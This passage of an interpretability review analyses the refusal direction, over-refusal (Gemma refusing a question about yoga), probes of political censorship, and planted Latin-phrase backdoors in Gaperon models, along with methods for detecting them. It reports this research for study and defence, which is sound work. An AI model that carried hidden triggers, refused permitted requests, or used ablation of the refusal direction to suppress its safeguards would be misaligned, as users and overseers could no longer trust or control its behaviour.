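LIMS and CAST add the rule "if the request is harmful, refuse" by hand, but chat models also learn such a rule in training. The best-known evidence about the learned rule concerns the "refuse" part. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the activations on 128 harmful instructions and on 128 harmless ones, then took the difference between the two averages. They did this at every layer and at every token that the chat format places after the user's instruction, and kept the vector that worked best in validation tests.

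Adding this vector, the refusal direction, made the models refuse harmless instructions, and removing it made them much less likely to refuse harmful ones. Arditi and colleagues therefore called the direction necessary and sufficient for refusal.

The vector is named for refusal, but it is computed from the difference between harmful and harmless requests. The models refused nearly all the harmful requests and answered the harmless ones, so a difference of means can't show whether the vector represents harmfulness or refusal. When the vector was added, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous. The model may have come to represent yoga as harmful, or it may have just begun a refusal and then supplied a plausible reason.

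Later work has qualified the claim that a single direction controls refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises a finding by Wollschläger and colleagues that infinitely many directions can control it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of unsafe and underspecified requests. The directions differed, but steering along them led to much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing too many harmless ones.

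Knowing the direction also isn't enough to identify the components that produce it. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) ranked 260,956 connections in one model by their effect on the refusal direction. When only the top 3,000 kept their normal values, the model refused 95.3% of 64 harmful prompts, close to the usual 93.8%. Disabling those 3,000 reduced refusals to 20.3%.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate representations

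To find out what the yoga example means, we need requests on which harm and refusal come apart. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used harmful requests that a model had accepted and harmless ones that it had refused. They scored each activation h by

s = cos(h, m₁) − cos(h, m₀)

where m₁ is the average activation on refused harmful requests and m₀ the average on accepted harmless ones. A positive score means that h is closer to the harmful group.

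At the last token of the user's instruction, the harmful requests that the model accepted mostly scored above zero and the harmless ones it refused mostly scored below, so the score tracked whether the request was harmful. At the last token of the chat format, just before the answer begins, the signs were reversed and the score tracked whether the model refused. This happened in all three models, though in Llama 2 7B only in the later layers.

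These results are averages across requests. When Zhao and colleagues used the score at the first position to classify single requests, they correctly identified 93.9% of the accepted harmful requests in Llama 2, but only 59.3% in Llama 3 8B and 54.6% in Qwen2 7B. A better classifier might identify more, but on these figures, the last two models could have failed to detect P in over 40% of the requests they wrongly accepted, rather than detecting P without doing Q.

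The researchers also computed a difference of means at each position, which gave a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them was about 0.1. That alone is weak evidence that they represent two concepts, since a model may represent the same concept differently at different positions. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction could make the model refuse 94% of harmless requests, and the refusal direction could make it refuse 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

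In a better test, steering along the harmfulness and refusal directions should produce different answers. Zhao and colleagues followed each instruction with a question about whether it could cause harm, and the model had to reply "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless instruction, such as one asking how to kill the lights in a room, the correct reply is "No". Steering Qwen2 along the harmfulness direction changed the reply to "Certainly", which is also a typical way to begin a compliant answer. Steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

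The two vectors therefore have different effects, even though both can cause refusals in ordinary conversation. The test is less informative about whether the refusal direction changes the model's assessment of harm, because a vector that only promotes negative words would keep the reply at "No" either way.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found a similar separation in a multilingual model. Harmful and harmless requests differed most in the middle layers, while the change that accompanied refusal was largest in the late layers and nearly perpendicular to the harm direction. Harmfulness and refusal could still be connected, since the toy gate connects p = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and q = (0, 0, 3) even though they are exactly perpendicular.

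### What the accuracy of a probe can show

Political censorship is another case where models detect much the same thing but respond differently. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, trained linear probes to distinguish questions on subjects that are politically sensitive in China from control questions. The probes reached 100% accuracy on their training prompts, but so did a probe for food versus technology and probes trained on randomly shuffled labels.

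Perfect accuracy is easy to get here because there are far more dimensions than prompts. With 24 prompts of each kind, a probe can fit the training set exactly if weights w and a constant b satisfy

w·hᵢ + b = yᵢ

for every prompt i, where yᵢ is 1 for sensitive prompts and −1 for controls. If an activation contains 4,096 numbers, as in Qwen3-8B, this gives 48 equations in 4,097 unknowns. Unless the activations are linearly dependent, there is a solution for any labels at all. (The argument against the LIMS definition of concepts used the opposite case, in which there are far more prompts than dimensions.)

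Even on new prompts, a probe could pass by recognising each subject it was trained on. Frank therefore trained the probe on all but one category and tested it on the one left out. A probe that recognises only Tibet and Hong Kong should fail on a question about Tiananmen Square. In four models, accuracy on the held-out categories was between 93.8% and 99.0%.

The probes evidently found something that the sensitive categories share, but it might be the subject of China rather than sensitivity. Frank's control prompts are generally parallel questions about other countries, so a direction for "about China" could pass the same test. Adding harmless questions about China to the controls would distinguish between these explanations.

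The models' answers varied much more than the probes' accuracy did. Reviewers read the answers that four models gave to 32 sensitive questions in Chinese. An answer could count under more than one heading:

| | Accurate | Propaganda | Evasive | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3% | 94% | 12% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 78% | 41% | 0% |
| GLM-4 9B | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% |
| Phi-4-mini | 34% | 9% | 59% | 0% |

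A second reviewer agreed closely on refusals and fairly well on propaganda, but much less on evasion. Refusals are an incomplete measure of Q because, as the table shows, Qwen2.5 refused none of the questions yet answered almost all of them with propaganda.

Another model, Yi 1.5 9B, refused none of the sensitive questions in English and 6.2% of them in Chinese, although probes could detect the political content. Frank concludes that training after the initial stage links a concept to a response, while detecting the concept requires almost no extra training. He compared finished models from different developers, which may also differ in many other ways. For harmful requests, part of the link seems to exist before this later training. *SafeEvo* (2026) found that base models, which have had no chat training, refused 15 to 48% of such requests.

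Frank removed the political direction from several models' activations to test whether it affects behaviour. After the removal, 39% of Qwen3-8B's 96 answers described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen Square. The direction in this model seems to represent the question's subject as well as its sensitivity. A similar problem complicates the search for a gate in the same model.

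### Four ways to rank attention heads

*How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) uses four methods on pairs of prompts to look for the components that connect detection to the response. In one pair, the first prompt asks what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989, and the second asks what happened at the Berlin Wall that year.

A toy example helps show why the methods disagree. Suppose head A adds (2, 0, 0) to the stream on the sensitive prompt. A later head B responds to the first number by adding (0, 0, 3), and only the third number affects the answer. Neither head adds anything on the control prompt.

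**Direct logit attribution** measures how much a component's own output favours a refusal. A model scores each possible next token by the dot product of the final stream with a vector for that token. Since the stream is a sum, each component's share of the score is

(u₁ − u₀)·x

where x is the component's output, u₁ is the average vector for common refusal tokens and u₀ is the vector for the first token of the control's answer. (Frank holds the final normalisation fixed, so that the shares still add up.) If u₁ − u₀ is (0, 0, 1), B scores 3 and A scores 0. The method identifies the heads that write the refusal, but it misses a head that works only through others.

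**Directional intervention** changes one head's output along a chosen direction and measures whether the control's answer becomes more probable on the sensitive prompt. It would find A with the first axis as the direction, but not with the third. Frank used a setting that pushes the output well past the point where its component along the direction is zero, so a large effect does not show how much the head normally contributes.

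**Activation interchange** swaps the head's whole activation between the two prompts, so it doesn't need a direction. Let ℓ be the average negative log-probability per token of the control's answer, which is higher when the answer is less probable. Then

necessity = ℓ(sensitive) − ℓ(sensitive, with the head's control activation)

sufficiency = ℓ(control, with the head's sensitive activation) − ℓ(control)

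These are the noising and denoising tests applied to one head. Frank divides both results by the gap ℓ(sensitive) − ℓ(control). If the gap is 5 and the first swap lowers ℓ from 7 to 6.9, necessity is 0.1/5, or 2%.

**Gate knockout** sets a head's output to zero and recalculates the direct logit attribution of later heads. Knocking out head A lowers head B's score from 3 to 0. Only this method directly tests whether one head depends on another.

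Frank calls a head a candidate trigger if it passes both interchange tests, and a candidate amplifier if it shows necessity but little sufficiency. But in the toy example, inserting B's activation into the control prompt adds (0, 0, 3) directly, so B is just as sufficient as A. Heimersheim and Nanda's "Nobel Peace" neuron example illustrates the same problem. Interchange alone therefore can't establish which head comes first in a causal chain, so the evidence for a gate has to come mostly from the knockout results.

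### The gate head in Qwen3-8B

Frank's proposed gate is head 17 in layer 17 (L17.H17), one of the 1,152 attention heads in Qwen3-8B. It supplies less than 1% of the direct logit attribution, and it ranked between 277th and 314th under four definitions of the refusal and answer tokens. A later head, L22.H7, ranked first under directional intervention. Of the ten heads that Frank tested by interchange, L17.H17 best combined necessity (1.13%) and sufficiency (0.34%).

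Removing L17.H17 weakened the refusal contributions of five of the six later heads he examined and strengthened the sixth. Frank applied the same methods to Phi-4-mini and Gemma 2 2B:

| | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-mini | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate head | L17.H17 | L13.H7 | L13.H2 |
| Necessity | 1.13% | 3.4% | 8.4% |
| Later heads examined | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Weakened when the gate is removed | 5 | 4 | 2 |
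| Weakened, with a 95% interval that excludes zero | 5 | 3 | 2 |

In each model, one later head became stronger, again with an interval that excludes zero. In Phi, this was L16.H13, which Frank describes as the top amplifier. An amplifier that contributes more when its trigger is missing doesn't fit a simple chain from gate to amplifier to refusal. It might be compensating for the loss, as backup heads do in other circuits.

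Very small changes can also be artefacts, because removing a head alters the final normalisation, which rescales every other head's contribution. In Gemma, Frank included two heads that come before the gate and can't depend on it, and they still changed by −0.0010 and +0.0004. The two weakened heads after the gate changed by much more, −0.0049 and −0.0097. Some of the changes in Qwen are as small as −0.0024, and the paper has no comparable earlier heads for that model.

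Another control for Qwen compared the gate head, L17.H17, with ten random heads from similar layers on 20 pairs of prompts. Removing the gate head weakened the later heads' contributions by 10.51% on average, compared with 3.91% for the random heads and 7.66% for the most disruptive of them. The gate head is therefore more influential than the random heads tested, but the later heads keep about 90% of their contribution without it.

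### What the small percentages measure

The interchange effect is small but doesn't appear to be noise. Frank randomly reversed the signs of the measurements for each pair 10,000 times. None of the ten heads reached the observed product of necessity and sufficiency, 9.18 × 10⁻⁴, in any of these trials.

The effect's connection to refusal is less clear. An answer about the Berlin Wall would be improbable after a question about Tiananmen Square even in a model that never refused anything. Dividing the observed product by 0.0113 × 0.0034 and taking the square root gives an estimated gap of about 4.9, which means that each token of the control's answer is, on average, more than 100 times less probable after the sensitive question. Most of this gap probably comes from the change of subject.

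This could make a head that strongly affects refusal look unimportant, because the percentage is a share of the whole gap. It could also make a head that only carries the subject of the question look like a gate, because swapping its activation would make an answer about Berlin more likely. A fairer measure would compare the probability of a refusal with the probability of an accurate answer to the same question.

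Qwen also rarely refused these prompts. Three AI judges labelled 9 of its 120 answers as refusals, eight of them about Tiananmen Square, and 84 as factual. In a separate run, one person marked 22 answers as refusals and another marked 44. By any of these counts, the averages for L17.H17 come mostly from questions that the model went on to answer.

The search may have missed better candidates. Frank first ranked all the heads by direct logit attribution, although this is the method most likely to overlook a gate. Frank then used directional intervention to choose ten heads for interchange testing. A later screen ranked L31.H3 first in Qwen, but that head was not among the ten. L17.H17 is the best trigger Frank tested, but Frank never ran an interchange test on the other 1,142 heads.

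Most of these experiments also leave out the MLP blocks, which supply about 23% of the direct attribution on the 120 varied prompts and about 61% on prompts about a single subject. When Frank applied interchange to whole MLP blocks in Qwen, the strongest had an effect of 5.2 to 8.7 on an internal measure of sensitivity, compared with around 2 for the gate head. This doesn't make the head irrelevant, because a whole block contains much more than one head does, but a circuit without MLP blocks is incomplete. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) found that in six Qwen models, harmfulness remained decodable while the model reasoned, but the MLP blocks wrote strongly towards refusal only when the answer began.

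### Whether the model still refuses

The strongest evidence about behaviour comes from Phi. Frank generated 720 answers to 120 prompts, either with no intervention or with an intervention on one of five sets of heads. Two people who didn't know which condition an answer came from judged whether each of 198 answers was a refusal, and agreed on 194. A third person settled the other four.

Phi refused all 33 prompts without an intervention and 32 with an intervention on the gate head alone. By the interval method Frank uses for such differences, a true drop of up to about 15 percentage points is still consistent with this sample. Intervening on ten heads across several layers reduced refusals to 8, while intervening on a mixed group of 26 heads reduced them only to 14. The larger group may have had less effect because some heads work against refusal, as Frank's correlations between heads suggest.

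Frank discloses one weakness in the human scoring. He chose the subset after the first rater had attempted 320 answers, so it wasn't the original plan. He selected it without using the text or scores of individual answers, and the effect of the ten-head group is too large for the late choice to explain. Of the 15 prompts scored both with and without the intervention on that group, 11 changed from a refusal to another response and none changed the other way.

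The internal measurements predicted these outcomes poorly. Across all the interventions, a change in Phi's activations along a sensitivity direction correlated with refusal at 0.43. Within each kind of intervention, the correlation was −0.09, so the measurement didn't help predict which prompts Phi would refuse, although there was little variation left to predict. In Gemma, an intervention on a whole band of heads reduced refusals only from 30 of 30 to 29 of 30, by an automatic count.

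Only one experiment suggests that a single head's activation can be enough to produce an actual refusal. Frank disguised requests so that Phi stopped refusing them, then inserted the gate head's activation from the undisguised versions. This restored refusals on 58 of 120 requests, according to an automatic count that nobody checked by hand. The same procedure restored none in Qwen.

### How far "gate" is justified

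Without L17.H17, several later heads contribute somewhat less to a refusal. The head therefore influences how strongly Qwen promotes refusal, but nothing shows that it decides whether Qwen refuses. The evidence for such a role is stronger for Phi's L13.H7 because its activation could restore refusals, but Phi almost always refused even without the head's normal contribution. Frank describes the gate as an upstream trigger, not a self-contained refusal mechanism.

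The interchange results fit an ADDER gate equally well. Chen and colleagues classify a component as an input to an ADDER gate if both noising and denoising detect it, and each input to the gate adds its own contribution. A head with a necessity of 1.13% and a sufficiency of 0.34% could be one small term in such a sum. The ten-head result in Phi would then mean that refusal fails once enough terms are missing.

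The word is harder to justify for other models. Frank screened nine more, with up to 72 billion parameters, and in each selected a head with a necessity of 1.0 to 4.7%. In Mistral 7B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 72B, the selected head is in the last layer, so it has no later heads to trigger. In Llama 3.3 70B, two screens identified different heads, and the one with the higher necessity had slightly negative sufficiency.

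Experiments on groups of heads provide better evidence for a link between detection and refusal. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) swapped the output of a group of detection heads between harmful and neutral prompts in six models, then measured how much a group of refusal heads wrote along the refusal direction. In five of the models, inserting the neutral output into the harmful prompt closed 19.5 to 34.6% of the difference in this measure between the two prompts. Inserting the harmful output into the neutral prompt closed 39.4 to 70.6%.

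These effects are many times larger than those of L17.H17, though they are effects on an internal measurement, not on the model's answers. The second swap also had a larger effect than the first, as we would expect if the refusal heads had other sources of the same information, as in an OR gate. The detection heads could then help start a refusal without being needed to sustain it.

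## A planted Latin phrase that switches a model from English to French

With a learned refusal, we can't be sure which condition the model detects. This uncertainty mostly disappears if a model's developers choose the rule themselves, as Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *Gaperon*, did for a family of English-French models from the French research institute Inria. The models have 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters. (Later papers call the smallest one the 1B model.)

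During pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, the models learned to continue an English text in French after one three-word Latin phrase and in German after another. Researchers call a planted rule like this a backdoor. Most worries about backdoors concern harmful behaviour, but these two are harmless, which allowed Godey and colleagues to release the models as a test case for safety research.

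Here P is the presence of the phrase, and Q is a continuation in French or German. Researchers can add the phrase to any English text, compare its effect with that of similar phrases, and measure Q with language-identification software. As with LIMS, they know the rule in advance, but they still have to find the circuit.

Godey and colleagues tested the triggers on 1,000 English documents that weren't in the training data. The models switched to the intended language in these percentages of cases:

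| | 1.5B | 8B | 24B |
|---|---|---|---|
| French trigger | 91.2 | 98.9 | 99.3 |
| German trigger | 89.6 | 98.3 | 99.0 |

The rule is therefore more reliable than any of the LIMS circuits, although a fixed phrase is much easier to detect than a hallucination. Godey and colleagues don't report how often the models switch language without the phrase.

### Heads that the trigger shares with ordinary French

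In February 2026, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, looked for the components that respond to the triggers in all three models. They cut 1,000 English passages after 20 to 100 words and added either the real trigger or one of ten invented Latin phrases with the same number of tokens in each word. Another language model translated the rest of each passage. They then copied activations from the real-trigger run into the fake-trigger run and measured

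Δ = log p(first translated token, with the patch) − log p(first translated token, without it)

If a patch raises the token's probability from 1% to 10%, Δ is log 10, or about 2.3. This is a denoising test, so it measures sufficiency.

Patching whole layers showed that information about the trigger collects at the last token of the phrase, between 7.5 and 25% of the way through the network. In the 24B model, this happened within the first four to seven layers. The German trigger in the 1B model doesn't fit this range well, because information about it first appeared at an earlier token and reached the last token only around layer 12 of 16.

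Lasnier and colleagues then patched one attention head at a time, using its average output over all the real-trigger prompts, and ranked the heads by Δ. They made a second ranking without triggers by comparing a prompt containing French text with one containing English text, again measuring a French token. They did the same for German, Italian and Spanish.

To compare the top ten heads in each ranking, they used the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads in both lists divided by the number in at least one. If the lists share x heads, the index is

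J = x / (20 − x)

In the 8B model, the ten-head lists for the French trigger and ordinary French shared five heads (an index of 0.33). The German lists shared six (0.43). Across all models and both languages, the lists shared three to six heads (0.18 to 0.43). The 8B model has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of ten would share 0.1 heads on average.

The researchers conclude that the triggers "hijack" the model's existing language circuits. Italian and Spanish have no triggers, but the model uses many of the same heads for them as for French and German. This supports the conclusion because it suggests that these heads deal with output language in general.

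But random lists are an easy baseline to beat, because both rankings favour heads that raise the probability of a French token. A head near the end of the network that makes French words more likely would score well in both, whether the trigger or ordinary French activated it. The overlap is good evidence that the trigger and ordinary French share part of the computation that produces French output, but not that they share an earlier representation.

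The most important shared head in the 8B model is head 17 in layer 27. Its average output after the French trigger was similar but not identical to its average output on French text, with a cosine similarity of 0.37. Across the models and languages, this similarity ranged from 0.13 to 0.80, while outputs for different languages were closer to perpendicular.

Lasnier and colleagues also tested whether the shared heads are necessary by disabling them. This made German continuations harder to predict in all three models, both with the trigger and on ordinary German. For French, it had no significant effect in the 8B and 24B models, so the shared heads don't appear to be necessary for the French switch in the 8B model. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that the 8B and 24B models have several ways to produce French because their training data contained so much of it.

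### Three phases in the 8B model

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues traced this French switch from input to output in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (May 2026). They measured LD, the average score of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English tokens, just before the model writes its next token. On 100 prompts, the median LD was +5.5 with the trigger and −0.7 without it.

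To find the components responsible, they replaced the initial vectors of the nine trigger tokens with random noise and restored one activation at a time:

recovery = (LD restored − LD noised) / (LD triggered − LD noised)

The median LD with noise was about −0.9. If restoring a component raises it to 3.1, for example, the recovery is 4.0/6.4, or 62.5%.

They describe three phases, with layers numbered from 0 to 31:

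1. **Composition (layers 3 to 7).** Attention heads collect information from the trigger's nine tokens at the last one. No head has a recovery of more than about 3%, and the top ten heads together account for 20 to 25%.
2. **Propagation (layers 8 to 30).** The signal stays in the residual stream at the last token. No MLP in these layers has a positive recovery.
3. **Readout (layer 31).** The last MLP turns the signal into higher scores for French tokens, with a recovery of about 62%.

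The attention heads in layer 17 don't fit this description well. Their combined recovery is 22%, but it varies widely between prompts, and disabling them didn't reliably stop the switch.

To test necessity, the researchers left the trigger tokens intact but replaced the stream at the last token with its noised version, one layer at a time. This removed nearly all of the effect at every layer. That was inevitable in the last layer, because the next token depends only on that position. The result is more informative in earlier layers, where later heads could still have read the other eight trigger tokens but apparently can't use them to restore the signal.

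Random noise also damages the model's text more broadly. In 6 of 10 outputs the researchers read, the model produced repeated characters, pieces of code or similar nonsense. They therefore repeated the main measurements, replacing the trigger tokens with common English words instead of noise. The recovery from the last MLP changed by no more than about three percentage points. But restoring the stream at layer 3 gave 47% recovery with English words, compared with 1% with noise, so we shouldn't rely too much on the exact point where composition begins.

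The experiments also show that the model learned a condition closer to "these three words in almost any order" than to the exact phrase its developers chose. When Kulumba and colleagues reordered the words, four of the five new orders still triggered French at least 96% of the time, and the full reversal did so 69.8% of the time. When they scrambled all nine tokens, only 12% of prompts favoured French. Most of the reordered phrases therefore cause false activations by the developers' rule, though ordinary text is unlikely to contain these words together.

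Kulumba and colleagues suggest that some heads assemble each word from its tokens and that the results then add up at the last position, where their order hardly matters. This would work like the sum in the toy gate. But they don't report removing one word at a time, so we can't tell whether all three words are needed, as in an AND gate, or two would be enough.

### A signal that language probes miss

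Kulumba and colleagues also trained a linear probe at each layer on 30 pairs of French and English sentences. The probes correctly classified ordinary French at every layer. They mostly classified triggered prompts as English in the middle and later layers, most clearly from 17 to 26, and confidently classified them as French only at the very end. Yet replacing the residual stream at the last token in any of those layers stopped the switch, so those layers must have carried the signal for it.

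They conclude that the signal travels in a subspace orthogonal to the model's natural direction for French. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the probes miss the signal. To find the natural direction, they subtracted the activation for each English sentence from the activation for its French translation. The differences pointed in similar directions only in layers 0 to 5. They acknowledge that layers 16 to 29, where the signal is hardest to see, have no stable French direction for it to be orthogonal to.

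The probes may also have learned to detect the language of the text so far instead of the language of the next word, because the two always match in the 30 pairs. A triggered prompt is English text that is about to continue in French, so a probe for the language of the text so far would correctly classify it as English, whatever the model was about to write. Prompts that ask in English for a French translation would help distinguish the two kinds of probe, because they also combine English text with a French continuation.

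### Detecting the trigger and controlling the switch

In *LLM Forensics*, published in September 2026, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues used translation prompts as one of their controls. They trained sparse autoencoders on the 1B and 8B models at three sites: the residual stream, the output of a layer's attention heads and the output of its MLP. They then measured how well each latent's activity distinguished the last token of 5,000 triggered prompts from 10,000 translation examples and 100,000 samples of pre-training text.

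The researchers call a latent with a high F1 on this test a detector. A latent counts as a causal handle if setting it to zero stops the switch on triggered prompts, if adding its direction to the activations on ordinary English prompts causes a switch, or both. The table gives the best figures from four autoencoders at each site in layer 15 of the 8B model, and figures in the same row can come from different autoencoders. "Drop" is the fall in the switching rate when the researchers zero up to ten selected latents.

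| Trigger and site | Detection (F1) | Switches caused without the trigger | Drop with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, attention | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French, MLP | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French, residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| German, attention | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| German, MLP | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
| German, residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

All three sites have perfect detectors, but only the residual stream gives much control. One residual-stream autoencoder produced the best results for both languages. Setting its selected latents to zero reduced French continuations from 82% to 3% and German ones from 92% to 0%. The model then usually continued in English, so the intervention didn't simply break its text.

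The three phases would lead us to expect some of the difference between sites. By layer 15, the signal is already in the residual stream, and the layer's own heads and MLP add little to it. Removing a latent from one layer's output leaves the contributions of earlier layers in place. Attention latents in layers 3 to 7, where the signal forms, might be better targets, but Antoun and colleagues trained only residual-stream autoencoders on those layers.

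A comparison within the residual stream gives better evidence that detecting the trigger differs from controlling the output language. Two of the four autoencoders had a latent that detected the French trigger with an F1 of 1.00. But when their reconstructions replaced the original activations, the model never switched to French, even with no latent set to zero. These autoencoders preserved enough information to identify the trigger but lost whatever later layers needed to switch to French. On English prompts, adding the directions of their selected latents produced French at most 1% of the time.

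In the last layer, the best French latent was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but its precision was 19%. It mainly promoted common French function words. Removing the selected latents in this layer didn't stop the switch, and the French rate rose from 71% to 77%. Antoun and colleagues interpret these latents as traces of a language choice the model has already made.

A latent that changes the output language when steered may have no special connection to the trigger. Some autoencoders trained on text without any triggers had latents that, when steered, produced French on 91% of English prompts and German on 93%. Removing latents on triggered prompts is a better test of whether they carry the trigger's effect, though it could also remove part of what the model uses to write French in general.

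The 93% result is also hard to reconcile with Antoun and colleagues' explanation for the zeros in the German rows. They suggest that the model saw too little German in training for adding one direction to produce it, but one direction was enough in the autoencoder trained without triggers. The latents that detect the German trigger may not be the ones that produce German.

In the autoencoder with the strongest results, the same latent was the best detector of both triggers. It could score highly on each because neither test included the other trigger among its controls. Whether this latent is on or off can't determine which language follows, so something else must carry that information. The 8B model's autoencoders had latents that detected both triggers well in 13 of 27 layers, while the 1B model's had none in 10 layers.

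These methods depend on knowing the trigger. About 1% of the training text for the autoencoders in the table contained a trigger. Even for the autoencoders trained without triggers, Antoun and colleagues used triggered prompts to choose which latents to examine. An auditor who suspected a backdoor but didn't know its trigger couldn't choose latents this way.

### Shared heads and a separate signal

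Lasnier and colleagues say that the trigger reuses the model's existing language components, while Kulumba and colleagues say that the trigger's signal travels separately from the signal for ordinary French. Both claims can be true because two perpendicular signals can activate the same component.

Suppose that ordinary French text adds (1, 0, 0) to the stream and the trigger adds (0, 1, 0). A neuron with weights (1, 1, 0) and a threshold of 0.5 works like an OR gate. It fires in both cases and adds (0, 0, 3), which makes French tokens more likely. A probe along (1, 0, 0) would miss the trigger, even though the trigger leads to the same output as ordinary French.

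The heads' locations support this explanation. Three of the heads that the French trigger shares with ordinary French are in layers 27 and 30, after the layers where the probes fail most clearly. Similarly, some autoencoder latents at layer 15 respond to the trigger but almost never to translation prompts or other text, whereas the best latent in the last layer also responds to plenty of other text.

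Kulumba and colleagues don't see a conflict either. They write that the last layer processes the trigger signal and ordinary French in the same way, and they take this as confirmation of the earlier study. However, they used ordinary French only as a reference for the probes and projections, and didn't patch the last MLP on it. Their experiments show that this MLP matters for the trigger, but not whether ordinary French depends on it in the same way.

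The two studies still disagree about the heads. Lasnier and colleagues found that single heads in layers 27 and 30 had clear effects, while Kulumba and colleagues report no positive contribution from any single component in layers 8 to 30, apart from the uncertain result for layer 17. This might be because the first study used fake Latin phrases as its control and measured one correct token, whereas the second used noise and averaged over sets of tokens. Patching the same heads and MLPs on triggered prompts, French text and translation prompts, with a single measure, would help settle the disagreement.

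### What carries over to other conditional behaviours

The Gaperon rules have an unusually simple condition. Early attention heads can recognise nine fixed tokens, but a harmful request can have any wording, and models seem to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones most clearly in the middle layers. We therefore shouldn't expect other conditions to form within the first quarter of the network. The models also write French all the time, whereas a backdoor for harmful behaviour might have to overcome safety training, which could require different components near the output. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing circuits in the same way.

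Antoun and colleagues expect the division into detecting the trigger, carrying its signal and producing the output to transfer better than particular layers or positions. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) report some evidence for a similar division. They studied rules planted in Qwen3-8B, including ones that made it refuse ordinary requests, give unsafe advice to users from a particular country or misjudge the sentiment of a text. Using three other rules, they found five latents that each changed strongly under at least two of the three, and tested whether these latents also controlled the rules they hadn't used to find them.

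Suppressing one latent eliminated the triggered refusals, but amplifying it on prompts without the trigger caused refusals only 39% of the time. Suppressing the same latent reduced the unsafe advice by 81%, while amplifying it had no effect. For sentiment, suppressing a different latent had no effect, while amplifying it produced the wrong answer 89% of the time. The difference between stopping a behaviour and causing it therefore also appears outside language switching. The behaviours shared latents only partially, since no single latent reduced a second version of the sentiment rule by more than 42%.

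The kind of training data a model learned a rule from may also matter. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared models that had learned such rules from two kinds of data. In a news-classification example, it examined the 60 latents whose contribution to the planted answer changed most. With one kind of data, 27 to 35 of these latents were active mainly when the affected model's input contained the trigger. With the other kind, only 10 to 16 were, and more of the latents were also active in ordinary processing. Removing latents that are also active in ordinary processing could stop the planted behaviour, but would be more likely to affect the model's normal answers too.

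## LiSeCo: a guarantee on activations

Researchers tested the gates described so far by measuring how often the intended behaviour followed. Proposition 3.3 in the LIMS paper couldn't replace these measurements, because it holds even for a useless gate. *LiSeCo* (Cheng and Amo Alonso, 2024) provides a mathematical guarantee. Its method, Linear Semantic Control, defines a region where the activation has to end up and computes the smallest change that takes it there. The guarantee covers the activation but not the text that the model then writes.

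### The smallest change that satisfies a probe

For each layer, Cheng and Amo Alonso train a linear probe to predict an attribute of the text, such as the probability that a classifier would label it toxic:

f(h) = ρ(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation at the last token, w is the probe's weight vector, b is a constant and ρ is the sigmoid function. (The paper leaves out b, which only shifts the boundary.) The user sets a limit τ on the score. Because ρ always increases, f(h) ≤ τ is equivalent to

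w·h ≤ c, where c = ln(τ/(1 − τ)) − b

The activations that satisfy this form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. We want the shortest vector δ that puts h + δ in the half-space.

If w·h is already at most c, the shortest δ is zero. Otherwise, split δ into a part along w and a part perpendicular to w. The perpendicular part makes δ longer but doesn't change the probe's score, so the shortest δ has none. This leaves δ = kw, and the shortest such vector stops exactly at the boundary:

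w·h + k|w|² = c, so k = (c − w·h)/|w|²

One formula covers both cases:

h′ = h − w·max(0, w·h − c)/|w|²

This is the projection of h onto the half-space, or the allowed point closest to h.

In the toy model, let w = (0.6, 0.8, 0), b = −4 and τ = 0.5. Then c = 4 and |w|² = 1. The harmless request (2, 1, 1) has w·h = 2, which is below c, so it doesn't change. The harmful request (3, 4, 1) has w·h = 5, which exceeds c by 1. Subtracting w gives (2.4, 3.2, 1), with w·h′ = 4, and the probe's score falls from 73% to exactly 50%.

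LIMS and CAST need a threshold and a separate steering strength. In LiSeCo, τ determines both, because the size of the change depends on how far the activation is outside the region. A stricter limit therefore also opens the gate more often. With τ = 0.005, the upper limit in Cheng and Amo Alonso's main comparisons, c drops to −1.29 in the toy model. The harmless request is then outside the region too, and LiSeCo moves its activation by 3.29.

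The user can also set a lower limit, and LiSeCo then raises any score below it. But the user can't choose Q freely, because LiSeCo uses the same direction for sensing and steering. Its rule is "if the probe classifies the activation as toxic, change it until the probe no longer does". In the toy model, refusal depends on the third number, which LiSeCo doesn't change, so the model wouldn't refuse the harmful request. Linear probes in *AxBench* detected concepts well but steered poorly, which is another reason for caution.

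### What the guarantee covers

After the change, the probe's score is within the chosen limits at every controlled layer and for every new token. This follows from the algebra for any input, including an attacker's. It requires only that the probe has the form above, w isn't zero, and the probe's score can reach the limits. Cheng and Amo Alonso control layers 8 onwards, roughly the last two-thirds of each model.

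The change is the smallest possible at each layer, but not necessarily over the whole network. Finding the smallest total change would require accounting for all the later layers, and there is no simple formula for that.

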